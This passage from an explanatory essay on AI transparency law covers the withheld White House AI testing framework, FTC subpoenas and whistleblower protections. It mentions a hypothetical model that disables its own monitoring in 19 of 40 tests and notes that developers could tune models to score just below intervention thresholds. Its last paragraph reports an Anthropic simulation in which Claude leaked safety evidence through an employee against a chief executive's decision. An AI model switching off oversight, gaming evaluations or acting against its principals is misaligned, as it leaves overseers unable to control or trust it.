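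The agency might still refuse. One exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which Marlow would say includes the result. Another protects internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president. Officials can use it to withhold an entire report, as the Department of Homeland Security did in *Council on American-Islamic Relations* with a report on screening travellers that a presidential order had required. A third exemption covers national security information, but only if officials have properly classified it, as the D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) restated.

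### The unreleased White House framework

The White House's framework for testing AI models before release shows how these exemptions work. The framework is a set of rules, not a finding, but without seeing it, outsiders can't tell what the government tests or which results to ask for.

The rules could also matter a great deal to developers. In June 2026 a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two of its models within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats to democratic institutions.

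Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but Semafor reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the document. The White House did plan to brief AI companies. According to Protect Democracy, an unnamed official told reporters on 3 August that the White House wouldn't necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified.

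Four days later, Protect Democracy requested the framework's text and records on its participants, the terms they had agreed to and its legal basis (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). The group sued four agencies on 1 September, arguing that it needed the records quickly because developers release new models every few weeks (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

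By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and index.

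| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | Classified information; secrecy under a 2015 cybersecurity law; deliberation or presidential communications |
| Draft of the executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Deliberation, legal advice or presidential communications |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about which partners could use a model early | 46 | Classified information; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

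The classification claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the framework later, which the rules sometimes allow. The deliberation claim also looks weak for a finished document, because that protection normally ends when the government makes its decision. The protection for presidential communications can cover final documents, so the government may still win on that ground.

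Some secrecy would be reasonable. If the seven pages specify the level of hacking ability at which the government intervenes, a developer could train a model to score just below it. But Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for the classified tests or thresholds. It seems unlikely that seven pages of rules for a voluntary programme contain nothing the government could safely release. A judge can read the pages in private and decide what can be released. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of early November.

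Through the lawsuit, the public still learned the framework's title, date and length, and the government had to give specific reasons for withholding it. Suing probably also sped up the answer. Protect Democracy got its answer in 12 weeks, while the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026), which sent the refusal, reported a backlog of 144 requests in the spring quarter.

### The FTC's demands

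A government can also force a company to hand over findings without making them public. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

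A subpoena can reach documents that no publication law covers, such as a shelved draft or emailed instructions to a researcher to soften a conclusion. But the FTC generally must keep what it collects in an investigation confidential, and the public can't obtain it through FOIA requests. The documents may become public if the FTC sues, or partly public if it describes them in a settlement. They probably won't become public if it closes the case quietly.

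An investigation makes documents harder to destroy, because deleting evidence after a subpoena can be a crime. But someone still has to release them, as a congressman did with DeNoble's nicotine study.

### Whether disclosure laws discourage testing

A company that has to publish every test result has a reason not to run tests. Suppose a test costs a company $1 million and has a 60% chance of a good result. Publishing a good result would add $10 million in sales, and publishing a bad one would lose $30 million. If the company can hide a bad result, and customers don't take its silence as a bad sign, the test is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = $5 million to it on average. If it has to publish either way, the test is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 − 1 = −$7 million, so it won't run the test.

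In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that companies gather more information when they can keep bad news to themselves, which can sometimes make voluntary disclosure better for society than mandatory disclosure. The difference disappears if companies have to pay for all the harm their products cause, because they then gain nothing by hiding a risk.

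The obvious remedy is to require developers to run tests as well as publish the results. The EU does this for the most capable models. SB 53 does it only indirectly, by penalising a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. A developer could respond by promising fewer tests, although it would have to publish the weaker framework and justify the change.

Some evidence from the chemical industry suggests that companies subject to a reporting law keep testing but don't report the results. The law that DuPont broke dates from the 1970s. In 1991 the EPA offered to limit the fines for companies that handed in overdue reports, and it received more than 10,000 studies, so these companies had clearly not stopped testing. But those studies can't show which tests companies decided not to run, so the law could still have discouraged some testing.

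There is better evidence for the worry that companies will write less down. In 2008 Google, which was facing legal scrutiny, advised employees to be careful what they wrote and set its internal chats to delete by default. Judges in three later antitrust cases criticised it for failing to keep evidence. Google was worried about lawsuits, not a disclosure law, but an AI developer's lawyers might give similar advice about risk assessments. A law can limit this by specifying which records a company must create and keep.

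The best argument for confidential reporting comes from aviation. In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many didn't trust an agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports, and pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

State AI offices could similarly publish an anonymised account of each incident instead of only annual totals. Anonymising would work less well than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Readers could often guess which company an account described, which would make the account more useful to them but less attractive to the company.

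## Whistleblower channels

When a company breaks a duty to publish, its employees are often the only people who know. Suppose Ruth, an engineer at Marlow, repeats Tern's test on the company's next model. The model switches off its monitoring in 19 of 40 attempts. Ruth's manager shelves her report, and Marlow calls the monitoring reliable in its published system card.

Whistleblower laws forbid Marlow from punishing Ruth for a protected disclosure, which means giving information to certain people for certain reasons. If she gives it to the wrong recipient or for the wrong reason, Marlow may be free to fire her even if every number in her report is right. The laws also don't require anyone to publish the report.

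### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can keep employees quiet long after they leave. Besides promising confidentiality, an employee may have to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts.

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign even though he could lose nearly $2 million. According to San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, who resigned that February, told a Senate committee that people who signed also had to keep the agreement secret, which meant a critic who went quiet couldn't explain why.

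Vox published the story on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents that allowed the company to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

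In June, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risks and to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted a promise not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

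Publicity changed OpenAI's policy much faster than a lawsuit could have, but only because someone was willing to risk $2 million and the company cared what recruits thought of it.

### What Ruth has to believe

The main laws all require Ruth to have a reasonable belief, not proof. A belief is reasonable if somebody with her knowledge could honestly hold it. The laws differ in what the belief must be about.

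| Legal test | Where it applies | How Ruth's report would fare |
|---|---|---|
| A breach of law | All employees in California; reports about the AI Act in the EU | Good if the system card was misleading enough to break the law; poor if the card didn't mention monitoring |
| A "substantial and specific" danger | US federal staff; New York; the proposed federal AI law | Fair if she can explain who might get hurt and how |
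| A danger from a "catastrophic risk" | Safety staff in California, under SB 53 | Poor unless she can link it to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |

The danger test is demanding, but a disclosure can meet it before anyone has died. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, who headed the US Park Police, told *The Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk. The government suspended and later fired her. A federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers got her job back in 2011.

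California's threshold is much higher. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to count, and that hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not either. The risk must also take one of a few forms, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. If a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the law doesn't treat the attack as a catastrophic risk, however large it is. Engineers can rarely quantify the damage a new model might do, so a careful engineer may decide that reporting is too risky.

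Only "covered employees" can use this part of SB 53, meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition might cover a large share of a company's staff or just its safety team, and a court may have to decide which. Ruth tests monitoring, so she probably qualifies. Tern's staff don't, because the law excludes contractors and outside evaluators.

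Earlier, broader drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but amendments in early September 2025 replaced dozens of lines. A spokesman for the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the participants.

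Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft of the bill, complained that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing, saying that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

The amendments weakened SB 53, but covered employees can still report a catastrophic danger that hasn't yet hurt anybody. San Francisco Public Press overstates the law's limits when it lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. LawAI explains that California's general labour law also lets any employee report a breach of SB 53, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Ruth's best argument is therefore about Marlow's system card, not the number of people its model might kill.

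### The internal line and the board

SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting line for covered employees. Ruth can use it if she believes in good faith that Marlow's activities pose a catastrophic danger or that Marlow has broken the law. To sue over retaliation, she must meet a higher standard, "reasonable cause to believe". If she reports a sincere but poorly founded worry, and Marlow finds out who she is and fires her, she may have no claim even though she used the line correctly.

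Marlow must update Ruth every month on what it is doing. It must also give its officers and directors the reports and its responses at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. A manager therefore can't lawfully keep a complaint from the whole board.

The line doesn't guarantee anonymity. If only three people ran the test, Marlow can guess who complained, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying to find out. LawAI also worries that a company could let its own lawyers run the line, although their duty is to the company. An internal report doesn't inform the public, but it would give Ruth a dated record showing that directors knew about the 19 failures, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later.

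Going directly to board members can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 interview that he had given some of them a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI later fired him for sharing a document with outside researchers. He said the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised with the board led to his departure.

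### Regulators and the EU reporting tool

A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and any employee in California can report a breach of law to a government agency. If Marlow is publicly traded and misled investors about its monitoring, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal corporate fraud law, may also protect Ruth (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*).

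None of this puts Ruth's report on the public record. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Sidley, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. The report might become public if the Attorney General sued Marlow, but LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger when no law has been broken.

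In November 2025 the EU AI Office opened a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives the timetable:

1. Ruth submits her report in any official EU language, with documents if she has them. She doesn't have to give her name.
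2. She uses a secure inbox to answer the office's questions while staying anonymous.
3. The office confirms within seven working days that it has received the report.
4. Within 14 working days, it tells her whether it is competent to handle the case.
5. It gives her feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three dedicated staff receive all reports sent through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing tool, and that they need a whistleblower's consent to share their identity with third parties. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, gave limited advice on the tool's policies and says it can't verify how well the protections work. The European Commission's page about the tool gives no usage figures, so outsiders can't judge whether employees trust it.

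For the tool's first eight months, confidentiality was the main protection for people reporting breaches of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered these reports. It protects people with "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information is true and concerns a breach. An evaluator working for Tern under a European contract could qualify, unlike one in California. Ruth could use the tool from San Francisco, but the directive wouldn't stop Marlow from firing her. Feedback on a report goes to the person who made it, so the public may still hear nothing.

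### Congress and the press

A legislator can publish a report immediately. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A member could do the same with Ruth's finding of 19 out of 40.

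Ruth's position is less secure. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that SB 53 doesn't make clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". If members don't count, Ruth might have no protection for reporting a catastrophic danger to the people best able to publicise it. She should ask a lawyer before calling their offices.

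Journalists can publish just as quickly, but SB 53 gives no explicit protection to employees who approach them, even in an emergency. The EU directive protects them in limited circumstances. For example, Ruth would be protected if she went public after the authorities had failed to take appropriate action in time, or if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the public was in imminent danger. This is a sensible compromise because it gives officials a chance to act but doesn't let them bury a report by ignoring it.

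### What evidence Ruth can take

Journalists and regulators will take Ruth more seriously if she has the report, but copying it may break her contract or the law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, protects people from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. It doesn't cover giving the secret to a newspaper or reporting a danger that breaks no law, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a colleague's files.

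The EU directive protects people who obtain documents, as long as obtaining them wasn't itself a crime. It also lifts confidentiality duties if the person reasonably believes disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. Ruth would have a good argument for sharing her test results but a poor one for sharing Marlow's model weights or payroll.

A dispute at Google shows how copying documents can give an employer a reason for dismissal. In late 2020, Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of language models or remove its employees' names. Gebru said Google fired her after she objected, while Google said she had resigned. Her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, protested, and Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. The paper came out the next month, with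 university researchers among its authors.

Ruth may not need to copy anything. If she tells a regulator the report's title, date and location, the regulator can demand the report from Marlow, and Marlow can't easily deny that it exists. But this works only if the regulator acts before Marlow deletes the file.

### Federal scientists

The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 gives US government employees specific protection for exposing censorship of research. It defines censorship as any effort to distort, misrepresent or suppress research, analysis or technical information. To be protected, employees must reasonably believe that the censorship has caused or will cause a breach of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

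An employee of CAISI who knew of a buried evaluation could therefore argue that hiding it endangered the public. Federal employees can make such a disclosure to a journalist if the information isn't classified and no law specifically prohibits its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency's own regulations don't count as such a law, so an agency can't remove whistleblower protection by writing a secrecy rule. The case concerned Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about planned cuts to security on flights.

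But another federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation, which is a serious risk for someone holding Marlow's test data. The 2012 protection also excludes the NSA and other intelligence agencies. That matters more now that the June 2026 executive order has given the NSA a leading role in testing models' hacking abilities. NSA employees can report wrongdoing through official channels, but they can't rely on the 2012 protection if they go to the press.

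### The proposed federal law

Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, law enforcement, any member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company, but the bill doesn't list the press.

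If Marlow retaliated, Ruth would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and she could go to court if she had no decision after 180 days. She would have to show only that her report contributed to the retaliation. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Marlow couldn't use a contract to make her waive these rights.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends deleting the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". It argues that this wording might require Ruth to prove both that the danger was real and that Marlow's response was inadequate, while Marlow could point to a token measure as its response. The paper also recommends protecting outside evaluators, people who report breaches of state AI laws, and people who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent.

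Equity is another gap. Suppose Ruth earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million in equity. Marlow fires her and cancels the equity, and she wins her case two years later. Double back pay comes to $1.2 million. If she had kept quiet, she would have had her equity and $600,000 in salary, a total of $2.6 million. Unless the court also compensates her for the equity, she is $1.4 million worse off, ignoring interest and anything she earned elsewhere. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state that taking back equity counts as retaliation.

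The bill had not moved by May 2026, a year after its referral to a Senate committee, according to the tracking site BillTrack50. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but a motion to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed by 50 votes to 46, the watchdog group POGO reported in September. The amendment therefore had no floor vote, and its best chance was for negotiators to add it to the final text. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing separate House and Senate versions. As of 3 December, Congress was still deciding what to put in the bill, according to The Washington Sun.

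In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups that supports the protections opposed any deal in Congress that would pair the protections with a ban on state AI laws. Without those laws, employees would have fewer breaches to report, and regulators would have less power to act on the reports.

### What happens to whistleblowers

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the best-known study on the subject, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%.

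In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said that after exposing the fraud they were fired, quit under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. These are the employees' own accounts, and the study covers only frauds that came to light, so it would leave out people who reported a problem quietly and got it fixed. Ruth therefore can't get her exact odds from this figure.

Financial rewards seem to encourage whistleblowing. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. Whistleblower tips led to about 70% of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*.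 The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the argument. The proposed AI law offers no rewards, and a buried safety test may not have cost the government anything, so Ruth could face the usual risks of whistleblowing with no prospect of a reward.

Legal protection can also fail when a law defines too narrowly who is covered. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries' employees. An AI law that protects only a developer's own workers could leave Tern's staff unprotected in the same way.

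Enforcement can be slow even when the law is clear. The board that hears federal employees' appeals had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands piled up. By the time a scientist won such a case, the suppressed evaluation might describe a model no longer in use.

Proving why a company fired someone is difficult too. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't settle who is right. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show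 otherwise. This would help employees who have no access to their managers' emails. It might also tempt someone who expects to lose their job to file a weak complaint first.

### Objections to protecting more disclosures

Ruth could be wrong. Another team may have fixed a fault in her test without anyone telling her. A regulator can ask Marlow about this before acting, but a newspaper may have only Ruth's side. This is a good reason to encourage people to go to a competent authority first, but it doesn't justify denying them protection if they make an honest mistake.

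Partial disclosures can mislead even when the documents are genuine. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and regulators internal research, including surveys in which some teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Facebook replied that the news reports had left out favorable findings. It said that for 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse. The leak may have given some readers a lopsided picture, but it also led Facebook to release more of the evidence, publishing two of the research presentations with its own comments.

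Leaks can also endanger people, but Ruth can leave out the commands that switched off the monitoring and keep the count, as Tern did in its public version. The law could require this by protecting a public disclosure only if it contains no more dangerous detail than is necessary to reveal the problem.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that legislators must weigh this concern against disclosure, but argues that the federal bill does so better than California's law while protecting more people. Confidential reports to officials reasonably address most of the concern, since a regulator has little reason to build a rival model.

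The effect on safety teams is harder to judge. Researchers do better work if they can share half-formed worries without seeing them in the news. After a leak, managers may give fewer people access to test results, and colleagues may write less down. But Marlow's staff will also stop raising problems if they see that nothing happens. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that American companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later and pay smaller settlements. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. It is still some evidence against treating frequent reports as a sign of disloyal staff.

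AI agents with access to staff messages are another potential source of leaks. In a simulation that Anthropic published in July 2026, its model Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of the company. It found conflicting safety results for a model about to launch, and a simulated chief executive told it he had decided to go ahead. The assistant then passed the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny and helped her leak it. Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour", according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026). The researchers had built the scenario to tempt the model, so it is weak evidence of how Claude would behave in a real office. Aengus Lynch, who led the research, asked who would be accountable for such a leak, since much of the information that persuaded Jenny came from the model. A real employee in Jenny's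 position would also have a legal problem, because she would have to show that her belief was reasonable when it rested mostly on what an AI had told her.
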